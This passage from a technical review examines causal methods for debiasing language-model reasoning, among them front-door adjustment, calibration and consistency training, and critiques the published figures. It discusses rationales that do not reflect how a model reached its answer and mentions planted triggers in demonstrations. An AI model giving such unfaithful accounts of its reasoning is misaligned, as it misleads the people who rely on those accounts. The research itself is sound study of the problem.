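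The patches may also understate it, because a patch in layer 8 leaves the original word's activations in the layers below, where the rest of the model's computation can still use them. Even patching the fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, and the method cuts off part of the inserted material when the two words differ in length. The true figure for these problems could be anywhere between the two measurements.

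The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps. Its CLB rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% with two look-ups to 29.7% with six, whereas Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. The more capable model was therefore more faithful, contrary to the trend that Lanham and colleagues found. The invented words may explain the different result, because neither model could know the answer without doing the look-ups. Two small models from one family are too few to show whether more capable models are generally more faithful, and the weaker one produced only 120 usable runs out of 250.

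Another internal test starts from concepts instead of steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They treat each feature as a concept and find those that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a rationale. They then remove the shared concepts from the direct run and measure the change in the probability of the answer ŷ:

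Δp = P(ŷ | h) − P(ŷ | h′)

where h is the original activation at the answer and h′ is the activation without the shared concepts. Removing them lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active concepts.

Similarity between the two runs poorly predicted this effect. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% had an above-median Δp, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. Some concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the written rationale. Finding the right concepts in the text, or even in the model's activations, did not show that those concepts had determined the answer.

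Wang and colleagues excluded every question on which a rationale changed the model's answer. On the remaining questions, a high Δp shows that the direct answer, given without a rationale, depends on concepts that are also active after the rationale. It does not show that writing the rationale affected the answer.

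## Correcting for hidden bias with front-door adjustment

The experiments in the previous section change the rationale itself. Statistical adjustment instead estimates the effect of an intervention from ordinary runs. DDbias, described earlier, needs a set of examples without the hidden confounder. Front-door adjustment, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, needs a mediator but no such examples. Several research groups have used the rationale as the mediator.

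Let X be the whole prompt, including the demonstrations and the new question, and A the answer. Suppose a stereotype, U, shapes both the questions people ask and the text from which a model learned to answer them. Part of the association between X and A then comes from U. If researchers could record U, they could use back-door adjustment, which averages over U's values, as in the opening section's formula for do(R = r). In practice they can't, because nobody has a list of the associations a model learned in training or a way to measure which ones are active for a given prompt.

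### The formula and its conditions

The front-door formula uses the rationale R, which anyone can read, and does not contain U:

P(a | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) · Σ_x′ P(a | r, x′) · P(x′)

It holds under three conditions:

- The prompt affects the answer only through the rationale.
- No hidden variable influences both the prompt and the rationale.
- Apart from the rationale's own effect on the answer, any association between the two runs through the prompt.

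The hidden bias may therefore act on the prompt and on the answer, but not directly on the rationale. The derivation has three steps:

1. Since the prompt acts only through the rationale, its effect splits into two parts: P(a | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | do(x)) · P(a | do(r)).
2. Besides X → R, one path connects the prompt and the rationale: X ← U → A ← R. Two arrows meet at A, which makes A a collider, and a collider transmits no association unless one conditions on it. So P(r | do(x)) = P(r | x).
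3. The rationale and the answer are also connected by R ← X ← U → A. Holding the prompt fixed closes this path, so P(a | do(r)) is the average of P(a | r, x′) over all prompts x′, weighted by how common each prompt is.

In this invented example, all three variables are binary. Half of the prompts have x = 1, and each of these leads to the rationale r = 1 with probability 0.8. The table gives the probability of the answer a = 1.

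| Rationale | Prompt x′ = 1 | Prompt x′ = 0 | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| r = 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Among the recorded runs with x = 1, the answer is 1 with probability 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.84. The formula replaces 0.9 and 0.6 with the averages in the last column, which gives 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.64.

Adjustment changes the estimated effect of switching prompts even more. If a prompt with x = 0 leads to r = 1 with probability 0.2, the recorded probability for x = 0 is 0.26 and the adjusted probability is 0.46. The recorded probability is 58 percentage points higher for x = 1 than for x = 0, but if the three conditions hold, switching from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the probability by only 18 points.

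### How Causal Prompting estimates the formula

Nobody can list every rationale a model might write, and many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, therefore estimate both parts of the formula by sampling:

1. The model writes 40 rationales for the question, after a few demonstrations with similar questions.
2. A version of BERT converts the rationales into vectors, and a standard clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts them into eight groups. The rationale closest to the centre of each group represents it. The group's share of the 40 rationales serves as P(r | x).
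3. For each representative, the method finds training examples with a similar wrong rationale. The new prompt shows these wrong rationales next to correct ones and asks the model to improve the representative in the same way. The model does this ten times, and the share of each answer serves as P(a | do(r)).
4. Each answer's score is the sum of its shares, weighted by the size of the groups. The highest score wins.

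If group k contains |C_k| of the m rationales, and the answer a appears n_k(a) times in T attempts, the score is

score(a) = Σ_k (|C_k| / m) · (n_k(a) / T)

The model's training examples supply the corrections in step 3. For mathematics, the correct rationales come with the dataset. For the other tasks, the model writes the rationales, and if its first attempt is wrong, it tries again with the correct answer in the prompt.

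This procedure differs from the formula in three important ways. First, the formula averages over prompts, weighted by how common they are, whereas step 3 uses one prompt for each rationale, with demonstrations chosen to correct that rationale. Second, the procedure keeps the question the same, because changing it would change the task. Averaging over other questions would also make little sense, since P(a | r, x′) is undefined when the rationale r could never occur with the prompt x′. Third, the model rewrites the rationale before it answers, so the experimenter has not really set R to r.

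In one published example, a merchant can buy either $5,000 of jewelry, which rises by 2.5% in a month, or $8,000 of gadgets, which rise by 1.2%, and the task is to find the most profit he can make. The right answer is $125, from the jewelry. Of the 40 rationales, 19 ended in $96 and 18 in $125, so an ordinary vote picks the wrong answer. Causal Prompting scored $125 at 0.755 and $96 at 0.1725.

The change came from the clustering. Six of the eight representatives concluded $125, and their groups contained 33 of the 40 rationales, so at least 15 rationales in those groups had reached a different answer. If each group had counted towards its representative's answer, $125 would have scored 0.825, higher than its score after the intervention. The clustering happened to help here, but groups that mix right and wrong answers could just as easily favour a wrong one.

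### Results and ablations

The table compares Causal Prompting with an ordinary majority vote over 40 rationales. Questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several documents. Scores for these two datasets are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference. The other scores are percent accuracy.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, vote | Llama-3-8B, Causal Prompting | GPT-3.5, vote | GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting |
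|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.41 | 87.95 | 80.21 | 85.44 |
| MATH, algebra only | 56.61 | 62.76 | 58.38 | 70.18 |
| HotpotQA | 52.70 | 58.50 | 41.60 | 58.20 |
| MuSiQue | 41.37 | 48.07 | 46.27 | 50.13 |
| sentiment about one aspect of a product | 75.92 | 79.06 | 74.59 | 80.13 |
| whether one sentence follows from another | 65.15 | 67.97 | 66.88 | 71.93 |
| fact-checking | 83.87 | 86.67 | 82.73 | 86.53 |

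Llama-2-7B, the third model, also improved on every task. All three models are now old.

The last three tasks include altered test items that should mislead a model relying on shortcuts. In the sentiment task, for example, some of the altered reviews praise one feature of a laptop and criticise the others. If the method reduces bias, it should help more on these items than on the originals. It did so in seven of the nine combinations of task and model. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the sentiment task rose from 73.53% to 78.69% on altered items and fell from 80.56% to 79.78% on the originals. On two tasks, Llama-2-7B improved more on the originals, so part of the gain there must have a different cause.

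These scores favour the adjustment because Zhang and colleagues used it only when agreement in the initial vote fell below a threshold, and they report the results for whichever threshold worked best with each model and dataset. When they applied it to every question, Llama-3-8B's performance on the three classification tasks dropped significantly. They suggest this happened because the wrong and correct rationales in the demonstrations usually have opposite labels, which can lead the model to reverse a correct answer.

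The next table shows what happened to Llama-3-8B when they changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 87.95 | 62.76 | 58.50 | 48.07 |
| random demonstrations in step 3 | 86.13 | 52.99 | 56.90 | 47.38 |
| encoder without contrastive training | 86.58 | 59.56 | 57.90 | 47.47 |
| eight random rationales, equal weights | 84.46 | 56.70 | 56.40 | 47.12 |
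| clustered rationales, equal weights | 81.35 | 45.07 | 55.10 | 41.29 |
| ordinary vote | 82.41 | 56.61 | 52.70 | 41.37 |

Removing the weights reduced performance the most, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for the front-door estimate. A simpler explanation is that the weights correct for clustering, which gives rare and common kinds of rationale the same number of representatives. When the method used eight randomly chosen rationales, which need no such correction, it kept most of its advantage on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but almost none on MATH.

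The result for random demonstrations also fits poorly with the causal account. Random demonstrations are closer to the formula's average over prompts than demonstrations chosen for similarity, but they did worse on all four tasks. The chosen demonstrations probably help because they show the model how to fix a similar mistake.

### Questions that come with documents

In many question-answering tasks, the prompt includes documents that can influence both the question and the rationale. Such influence violates the condition that the two have no common cause outside the model of the prompt.

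*DeCoT* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the documents supplied with a question to find rationales that ignore the evidence. In one example, the question asks where the heavy metal band that worked with Onyx on "Judgment Night" was formed. The band is Biohazard, from Brooklyn, but the documents also mention Kekal, a metal band from Jakarta. One rationale leads to Brooklyn and the other to Jakarta. When the researchers change the document to say that Biohazard comes from Chicago, the first rationale leads to Chicago, while the second still leads to Jakarta. DeCoT favours rationales whose original answers become less likely when the relevant facts change.

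Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, adapt the front-door formula to this setting. Their conditional version allows an observed variable, here the documents e, to influence both the question q and the rationale, provided that the calculation conditions on it:

P(a | do(q)) = Σ_e P(e) · Σ_r P(r | q, e) · Σ_q′ P(a | r, q′, e) · P(q′ | e)

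They then treat the question as fixed and drop the sum over q′. This removes the correction, because the remaining sum over rationales simplifies:

Σ_r P(r | q, e) · P(a | r, q, e) = P(a | q, e)

This leaves an average over documents, and U can still bias each term. In the worked example, the same shortcut would turn 0.64 back into 0.84.

The practical method, CFD-Prompting, is closer to DeCoT than to the formula. It samples 30 rationales and clusters them into five groups. It then has the model generate replacements for the five entities most relevant to the question, and builds five altered sets of documents, each with four of the entities replaced. For each altered set, the model writes new rationales. An original rationale scores well if many of the new ones resemble it and those lead to a different answer.

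That is a sensible test of whether the model uses the documents. But the quantity labelled P(A | c, q, e) is the share of answers that changed, not the probability of an answer. Any change counts, so a rationale that leads to erratic answers can score as well as one that follows the new facts. The previous section's patching experiments with invented words avoided this problem by requiring one particular new answer.

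On four sets of questions with documents, Llama-3-8B's average exact-match score was 40.62 with CFD-Prompting, 37.91 with Causal Prompting, 37.72 with DeCoT and 36.31 with ordinary voting. GPT-3.5's scores, in the same order, were 48.35, 46.34, 46.99 and 45.28. Adding 10% irrelevant text to SciQ's science questions lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 0.8 points with CFD-Prompting, 0.6 with DeCoT and 4.1 with voting. Since the drop was similarly small with DeCoT, the resistance to noise does not depend on the conditional front-door formula.

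### Shorter rationales and fewer samples

Causal Prompting needs 120 responses for each question it adjusts: 40 initial rationales and 80 revisions. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* introduces a method, ACPS, that reduces this to 21, with nine initial rationales in four groups and three revisions for each group. The rationales in ACPS are also much shorter, written as equations or a few keywords joined by arrows.

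ACPS is adaptive because a small classifier chooses between the standard and conditional formulas for each question. The choice has little effect on the calculation. ACPS keeps the documents fixed, so their probability multiplies every answer's score by the same number and cannot change the ranking. With either formula, ACPS ranks answers by the weighted vote from Causal Prompting.

With GPT-3.5, ACPS reached 84.45% accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 73.97% for Causal Prompting. Its exact-match score on HotpotQA was also higher, at 61.31 against 57.05. Causal Prompting was more accurate on GSM8K (84.18% against 81.50%) and CommonsenseQA (78.03% against 74.90%). Replacing ACPS's short rationales with full-length ones raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 48.33% to 52.95% on MATH and from 79.48% to 83.20% on fact-checking.

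Some of the published scores warrant caution. On MuSiQue, GPT-3.5 with ACPS scores 77.01 on exact match but 67.15 on F1. F1 gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for overlapping words, so its average over the same questions cannot be lower than the exact-match average. The voting baseline is also strangely weak. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.77% on GSM8K with voting, less than the 38.10% it scored with a single rationale. In the Causal Prompting experiments, the older Llama-3-8B scored 82.41% with voting.

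### Social stereotypes

*Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard front-door formula to social bias. One of its questions, from BBQ, describes security staff talking to a Jewish receptionist and a Black receptionist and asks who stole merchandise. Nothing in the text identifies a thief. The sampled rationales fall into three groups: those that cite the lack of evidence against either person, those that openly rely on a racist stereotype, and those that blame the Black receptionist through a vaguer argument about who might seem suspicious.

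The rest of the method closely follows Causal Prompting, with pairs of biased and corrected rationales as demonstrations. If the dataset has labels, the model writes one rationale for the correct answer and one for the stereotyped answer. Without labels, the model judges whether its first answer relied on a stereotype and writes a less biased version. The unlabelled method produces naturally occurring examples of bias, but it depends on the model detecting stereotypes in its answers.

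Yang and colleagues report that the method improved fairness without lowering accuracy in GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They also cite earlier evidence that some apparent reductions in bias come from models abstaining. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, a model could likewise learn from the corrected demonstrations to answer that it cannot tell, without reasoning any better about people.

### Does the rationale carry the whole effect?

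All these methods assume that the prompt affects the answer only through the rationale. In the previous section's editing experiments, many answers did not depend on the rationale. Zhang and colleagues cite similar evidence for including U in their graph, because a model may follow an implicit result instead of its written reasoning. But if the model works out that result from the prompt, the arrow runs from X to U. U then becomes a second route from the prompt to the answer, and the formula is not valid when there is such a route.

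In the worked example, when r = 1, the answer is 1 with probability 0.9 for one prompt and 0.5 for the other. Front-door adjustment treats this difference as hidden bias and removes it by averaging over the prompts. But if the prompt affects the answer directly and there is no hidden confounder, the difference is part of the prompt's real effect, and the correct value is 0.84, not 0.64. The recorded probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which value is correct.

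It is also unclear why a model's bias would influence the prompt. Yang and colleagues note that giving a model a concrete prompt can be seen as fixing the value of the query. On this view, the experimenter has already performed do(X = x), so repeated sampling measures P(a | do(x)) directly, with the model's biases included, and there is no confounding left to remove. A user who wants an unbiased answer is instead asking what the model would say without the biased association.

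The formula also fails if the hidden bias shapes the rationale. Wu and colleagues note that a valid mediator must be independent of the hidden bias, and that rationales written by the same model may not be. The stereotyped rationales about the receptionists are a clear example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave the arrow from U to R out of their graph, partly because a more complex graph would be very hard to handle. They argue that models often begin correctly and go wrong only in the last step. In the merchant example, though, that last step is part of the written rationale, which picks the gadgets because they are worth more in total. When the model was prompted to improve one such rationale, as the method requires, it answered $96 in all ten attempts.

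### Comparison with ordinary voting at equal cost

The gains in accuracy could still be useful even if the causal explanation is wrong, but in the main results the ordinary vote used 40 responses and Causal Prompting used up to 120. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two on Llama-3-8B with equal amounts of computation, increasing the vote to as many as 100 rationales and varying how often Causal Prompting made its adjustment. They report that Causal Prompting did better with the same computation and kept improving after the vote had levelled off. This is the most direct evidence that extra samples don't fully explain the gain, but it comes from the method's developers and appears only as a graph.

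Their tests of other settings allow a rough check. The table counts responses per question for Llama-3-8B, ignoring differences in length.

| Method | Responses | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary vote | 40 | 82.41 | 56.61 | 52.70 | 41.37 |
| Causal Prompting, one group | 50 | 83.40 | 44.14 | 55.60 | 32.19 |
| Causal Prompting, four groups | 80 | 86.35 | 47.77 | 56.40 | 43.18 |
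| Causal Prompting, 8 initial rationales | 88 | 82.11 | 54.84 | 56.10 | 42.40 |
| Causal Prompting, 20 initial rationales | 100 | 84.61 | 56.19 | 56.80 | 46.35 |
| Causal Prompting, standard settings | 120 | 87.95 | 62.76 | 58.50 | 48.07 |

On HotpotQA, Causal Prompting beat the vote at every number of responses tested. On MATH, it did worse than the vote with up to 100 responses and better with more.

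The table also gives an idea of how much the scores vary. With eight initial rationales and eight groups, each group contains one rationale, so this setting should be equivalent to the ablation with eight random rationales and equal weights. But their MuSiQue scores differ by 4.7 points (42.40 and 47.12), almost as much as the method's gain on that task. This gap apparently comes from either chance or an unreported difference in the procedure.

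Causal Prompting's advantage over voting was much smaller in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Its average exact-match score was higher than voting's by 0.7 points with Llama-2-7B, 1.6 with Llama-3-8B and 1.1 with GPT-3.5, but its average F1 score with Llama-3-8B was 1.3 points lower. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 scored 51.1 with Causal Prompting and 51.0 with voting, compared with 58.2 and 41.6 in the original experiments. Formatting problems may have lowered the original baseline's score, since GPT-3.5 with a single rationale scored only 11.7 in the original experiments and 43.9 in the later ones.

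In the ACPS paper's comparison under limits on response length, ACPS did better than Causal Prompting and a version of ACPS with full-length rationales. That comparison did not include ordinary voting, which beat ACPS in the main results on MATH with Ministral-3B, the smallest model, by 40.12% to 37.93%.

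## How far bias can be corrected without retraining

SRVF, ECI2D, DDbias and front-door methods such as Causal Prompting try to improve a model's answers without changing its weights, but they need labelled data or many extra responses. Simpler methods change one thing at a time: the output probabilities, the choice of demonstrations, the wording of the input or the form of the reasoning. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, is a useful comparison.

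### Adjusting the output probabilities

A model may favour one label before it processes the new input. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues traced this to models' preference for labels that are common in the demonstrations, labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in pretraining text.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the preference by giving the model the same demonstrations followed by an input without content, such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability for the real input by its probability for the empty one:

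q(y) = (1/Z) · p(y | P, x) / p(y | P, x₀)

P stands for the demonstrations, x for the new input and x₀ for the input without content. Z makes the results add up to 1. Here is an invented example with two labels:

| | positive | negative |
|---|---|---|
| probability after "N/A" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| probability after the new review | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| ratio | 0.875 | 1.50 |
| corrected probability | 0.37 | 0.63 |

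The model leaned towards "positive" for this review, but less than it did for no review at all, so the corrected answer is "negative".

Calibration removes a preference that applies to every input, but it can't remove the effect of a cue that appears in only some of them. In the "Tuesday" prompt, each label has two demonstrations. The model might give both labels a probability of 0.5 after "N/A" and still answer "positive" whenever a review ends with "Tuesday". Dividing both labels' probabilities for that review by 0.5 doesn't change the answer. Testing "N/A Tuesday" might reveal the bias, but only someone who already suspected the word would try it. Calibration can also lower accuracy when the preference is justified, for instance because most of the reviews are positive.

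In-context calibration, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also adjusts the output probabilities. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, say it aims to reduce the model's reliance on semantic priors in the demonstrations, which are associations the model already makes with the examples, such as linking a glowing review to the word "positive". They point out that the method needs access to these probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Both calibration methods are now mainly of historical interest.

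### Balancing the lengths of the demonstrations

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, changed the demonstrations, first to create a bias and then to remove one. They used seven two-label datasets covering sentiment, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. For each prompt they took the eight shortest texts with one label and the eight longest with the other, so length predicted the label even though every label was correct.

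To find out whether a model used length as a cue, researchers sorted the test items into six equal groups from shortest to longest and measured accuracy separately for each label. If the short demonstrations have label 1 and the long ones label 2, a model that has learned the pattern should do well on short items with label 1 and long items with label 2, and worse on the rest. Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, showed this pattern. The main results are for HANS and PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases.

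Like writing style, length can accidentally become a cue when examples with different labels come from different sources. Schoch and Ji note that length can also be a legitimate feature, for instance in identifying an author, so whether it is misleading depends on the task.

In tests on four OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, all four could learn the bias, but it neither grew nor shrank consistently with model size. Its strength depended on the combination of model and dataset.

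The number of examples mattered more than the size of the length difference. With Llama-3-8B on PAWS-X, the bias generally appeared at about eight examples and usually strengthened as the number rose to 32. A larger difference in length can't explain this growth, because the difference was greatest in the prompts with the fewest examples, which contained only the texts most extreme in length. On HANS, the models learned a bias even when the two classes differed by only about three tokens on average.

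Tang and colleagues found the opposite trend for planted triggers, which generally did less harm as the number of demonstrations grew. One possible reason is that a trigger is either present or absent, so a single example can reveal it, while a model may need several examples to notice a difference in length. As calculated earlier, adding examples makes a chance match between a feature and the labels less likely, but if length differs systematically between labels in the source of the examples, a longer prompt gives the model more evidence of that difference.

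For the second part of the study, Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo on 200 examples in which length predicted the label. They then gave the biased models 16 demonstrations, chosen in one of two ways:

- *Random lengths.* These demonstrations counteracted the bias from fine-tuning.
- *Opposite lengths.* If fine-tuning had paired label 1 with short texts, label 1 now had long ones. The models learned this new pattern and became biased in the other direction.

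The results appear as charts for each length group, so there is no single figure for the improvement. They still support breaking the link between the cue and the label rather than reversing it, since reversing it only replaces one shortcut with another.

Random selection works only if the pool itself is balanced. If nearly all the negative texts in the pool are long, most of the negative texts in a random sample will be long too. The bias in this experiment came from just 200 examples, and a bias from a model's original training may be harder to remove. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, for instance, ChatGPT's bias towards shared words persisted even with 16 demonstrations.

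### Replacing names in the input

When a cue is in the input, one can edit the input. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, did this for entity names. Their example is the sentence about Bill Gates going to Microsoft Building 99, for which GPT-3.5 chose "founder" over "visitor". The method has four steps:

1. Replace each name with a placeholder, such as "subject_entity".
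2. Ask the model for similar entities, such as Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos for Bill Gates.
3. Define the placeholder as any of these people, including the original one, and list them in random order.
4. Put the definitions before the edited text and ask the question.

With this prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "visitor". The placeholder keeps what the named people have in common, here that they are all in the technology business, and weakens what is specific to one of them.

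The causal reasoning is a form of back-door adjustment that averages over entity names. Unlike a hidden bias, names are visible in the text, so one can vary them. The method puts several names into one prompt and relies on the model to treat them as a group, rather than calculating the average.

Wang and colleagues tested it on text that contradicted what GPT-3.5 was likely to have memorised. In the reading task, they used passages in which a different entity of the same type replaced the original answer. In relation extraction, the sentence expressed a different relation from the one the entities originally had. Besides accuracy, they measured the memorization ratio,

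MR = P_o / (P_o + P_s)

where P_o is the probability that the model gives the original answer and P_s the probability that it gives the new one. Compared with the best alternative prompt, and without task instructions, the method raised exact-match accuracy on the reading task by 20.5 points and lowered the memorization ratio in relation extraction by 17.6 points.

A low memorization ratio doesn't guarantee accurate answers. When the placeholders had no definitions, the ratio dropped to zero, but the F1 score in relation extraction fell from 71.8 to 37.9. The model had lost the names that triggered the memorized answer, along with information it needed to find the correct one. Another variant put the original subject and object in the same position in their two lists. The memorization ratio rose significantly, apparently because the model could match the two names and use the old association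 again.

These tests included only conflicts between the text and the model's memory, so they don't show whether placeholders lower accuracy on ordinary text. A separate version of the method, which requires training, replaces the vector for each part of a name with a random mixture of that vector and its nearest neighbours. For RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, this raised the F1 score from 62.3 to 68.0 on a test with less entity bias and lowered it from 71.1 to 70.8 on ordinary data. These results suggest that the loss on ordinary text can be small.

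Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, provide a rough test of the same idea on newer models. They made two altered versions of PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. One swaps events to create unlikely situations, so that the model's associations conflict with the logic. The other replaces event names with random strings of letters, so the model should have no familiar associations to use.

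| Model and prompt | Original events | Unlikely events | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answer only | 83.50% | 61.25% | 78.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a rationale | 87.00% | 74.00% | 80.05% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 85.00% | 67.00% | 78.25% |
| GPT-4o, with a rationale | 86.50% | 80.25% | 80.50% |

Without a rationale, both models did much better on random strings than on unlikely events. With a rationale, GPT-4o did about equally well on both, so writing out the logic apparently fixed most of what replacing the names would have fixed. Replacing the names with random strings did not help on the original problems, where familiar associations probably support the right answer.

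### Arguing for every label

Many prompts already include rationales in their demonstrations. In one such method, X-ICL, a language model writes an explanation of the correct label for each demonstration. Honda and Oka extend this method to X²-ICL, which includes an explanation for every possible label. In a task with three labels, each demonstration contains three explanations followed by the correct label. For a new input, the model also writes an explanation for each label, then chooses the label whose explanation is most valid.

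The ordinary method picks the label with the highest p(y | x). X²-ICL first generates explanations r = (r₁, …, r_L), one for each of the L labels, and then picks the label with the highest p(y | r, x). A model that would otherwise have chosen the label suggested by a shortcut must now at least write an argument for the other labels first.

The prompts contained eight demonstrations. Two test sets came from the same sources as the demonstrations, and eight were deliberately different, including HANS and the difficult paraphrase questions in PAWS. The table gives averages of the published scores in percent.

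| Model | Eight shifted tests, ordinary prompt | Eight shifted tests, X²-ICL | Two familiar tests, ordinary prompt | Two familiar tests, X²-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 | 70.3 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 70.1 |

All five models improved on the shifted tests, but four of them lost accuracy on the familiar ones. Phi-4's average loss on the familiar tests was larger than its gain on the shifted ones. Honda and Oka suggest that the explanations may not follow the same patterns as the original text-label pairs, which would matter most where following those patterns works well. A user who expects inputs similar to the demonstrations may therefore be better off without X²-ICL.

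The improvement is only indirect evidence of less bias. The shifted tests differ from the demonstrations in several ways, and most do not isolate a single cue. HANS comes closest because it targets reliance on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 12.4 points on it, from 73.05% to 85.40%. GPT-4o gained only 0.8 points, less than the variation between sets of demonstrations.

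Tests with GPT-4o on ANLI, the hardest group of shifted tests, show that the format of the demonstrations matters. Telling the model to think step by step, without explanations in the demonstrations, worked about as well as X-ICL. Asking it to explore why each label could be correct did not improve results further, because it often gave a general explanation instead. It reliably argued for each label only when the demonstrations showed it how. Taking a vote among three sampled rationales also scored lower than X²-ICL.

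The arguments are post-hoc by design and shouldn't be taken as faithful. GPT-4o wrote each one for a label it had already been given, including the wrong labels. They are meant to make the model compare the options, but the comparison can still go wrong. In several failures, the model used outside knowledge that the task didn't allow. The method also needs a fixed list of labels, and a long list would make it slow.

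Gui and Ji found that worked examples can help on one task and hurt on another. They compared prompts that asked for a rationale with prompts that also included examples, both on PrOntoQA and on CLadder, a set of questions about formal causal inference.

| Test | GPT-4o, rationale only | GPT-4o, rationale and examples | GPT-4o-mini, rationale only | GPT-4o-mini, rationale and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
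| PrOntoQA, original events | 86.50% | 86.50% | 87.00% | 85.75% |
| PrOntoQA, unlikely events | 80.25% | 73.50% | 74.00% | 70.05% |
| PrOntoQA, random strings | 80.50% | 80.00% | 80.05% | 74.05% |
| CLadder, original events | 70.00% | 72.88% | 65.48% | 63.75% |
| CLadder, unlikely events | 71.15% | 71.15% | 66.73% | 64.33% |
| CLadder, random strings | 72.36% | 74.41% | 70.41% | 67.29% |

The examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.75 points on PrOntoQA's unlikely events but left it unchanged on the original ones, so testing only on the original ones would have missed the drop. The examples lowered all six of GPT-4o-mini's scores. Gui and Ji conclude that examples can help with complex tasks such as CLadder and may strengthen existing biases in simpler ones, but only GPT-4o improved on CLadder.

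### Telling the model to ignore a cue

An instruction to ignore the misleading cue is the easiest remedy to apply and requires no labelled data, but there is little evidence that it works. Si and colleagues found that describing the intended rule helped the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 but not the pretrained one. That remedy is slightly different, because a user can describe the right rule without knowing which wrong one the model might follow.

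Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, included warnings in four of their nine tests on GPT-3.5. They measured the biased reasoning rate:

BRR = P(biased answer | prompt with cue) − P(same answer | prompt without cue)

The cue always pointed to a wrong option. The rate was still 36 percentage points when an example had a wrong label, despite the warning. It was 67 points when the cue was an argument for a wrong option, even though the user said they did not know whether it was right. It was 14 points when the cue was an irrelevant fact about the first letter of an option, with a note that the fact might be irrelevant.

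The warnings were not enough to remove the bias. They may have reduced it, but Chua and colleagues did not report results for the same cues without the warnings. The wording was also fairly mild. A direct test would compare three prompts: one without the cue, one with it, and one with both the cue and an instruction to ignore it. It would also cover current models, which follow instructions much better than GPT-3.5 did.

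Another weakness of such an instruction is that the user has to know what the cue is. If the cue is an accidental pattern in a few-shot prompt, a user who knows about it can usually edit the examples instead.

### Training a model to ignore cues

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method that Chua and colleagues propose, changes the model's weights so that it reasons as if the cue were absent:

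1. The model answers a question without a cue and writes a rationale.
2. The researchers add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. They fine-tune the model to produce its original rationale and answer when it reads the version with the cue.

The method needs no correct answers because its target is the model's own response to the clean prompt. The cue points to a random option, which is sometimes right, so the model can't learn to reject whichever option the cue points to. Rejecting it every time would be the same mistake as the reversed lengths in Schoch and Ji's experiment.

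Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on only one type of cue, a user's suggestion that a certain answer might be correct, in many wordings. They then tested it on other types of cue and on questions from other datasets. As a control, they gave GPT-3.5 the same amount of training on its own responses to clean prompts. The table gives biased reasoning rates in percentage points.

| Cue | Before training | Control training | BCT |
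|---|---|---|---|
| user's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| wrong answer in an example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| black squares in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| outcomes of bets in the examples | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Three of the new cues were in few-shot examples. The one with bets is most like a pattern that could arise by accident. The model had to use a bet's expected value to decide whether it was worth making. In the examples, every bet worth making had won and every other bet had lost, so the outcome gave the same answer as the correct calculation. In the test question, they gave different answers.

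Training on a user's suggestion therefore also helped against misleading examples, although nothing in the training data resembled them. With black squares, the rate fell by 31 points, but the control training alone lowered it by 18. Compared with the control, BCT lowered the rate by a further 13 points for the squares, 18 for the wrong answer and 8 for the bets.

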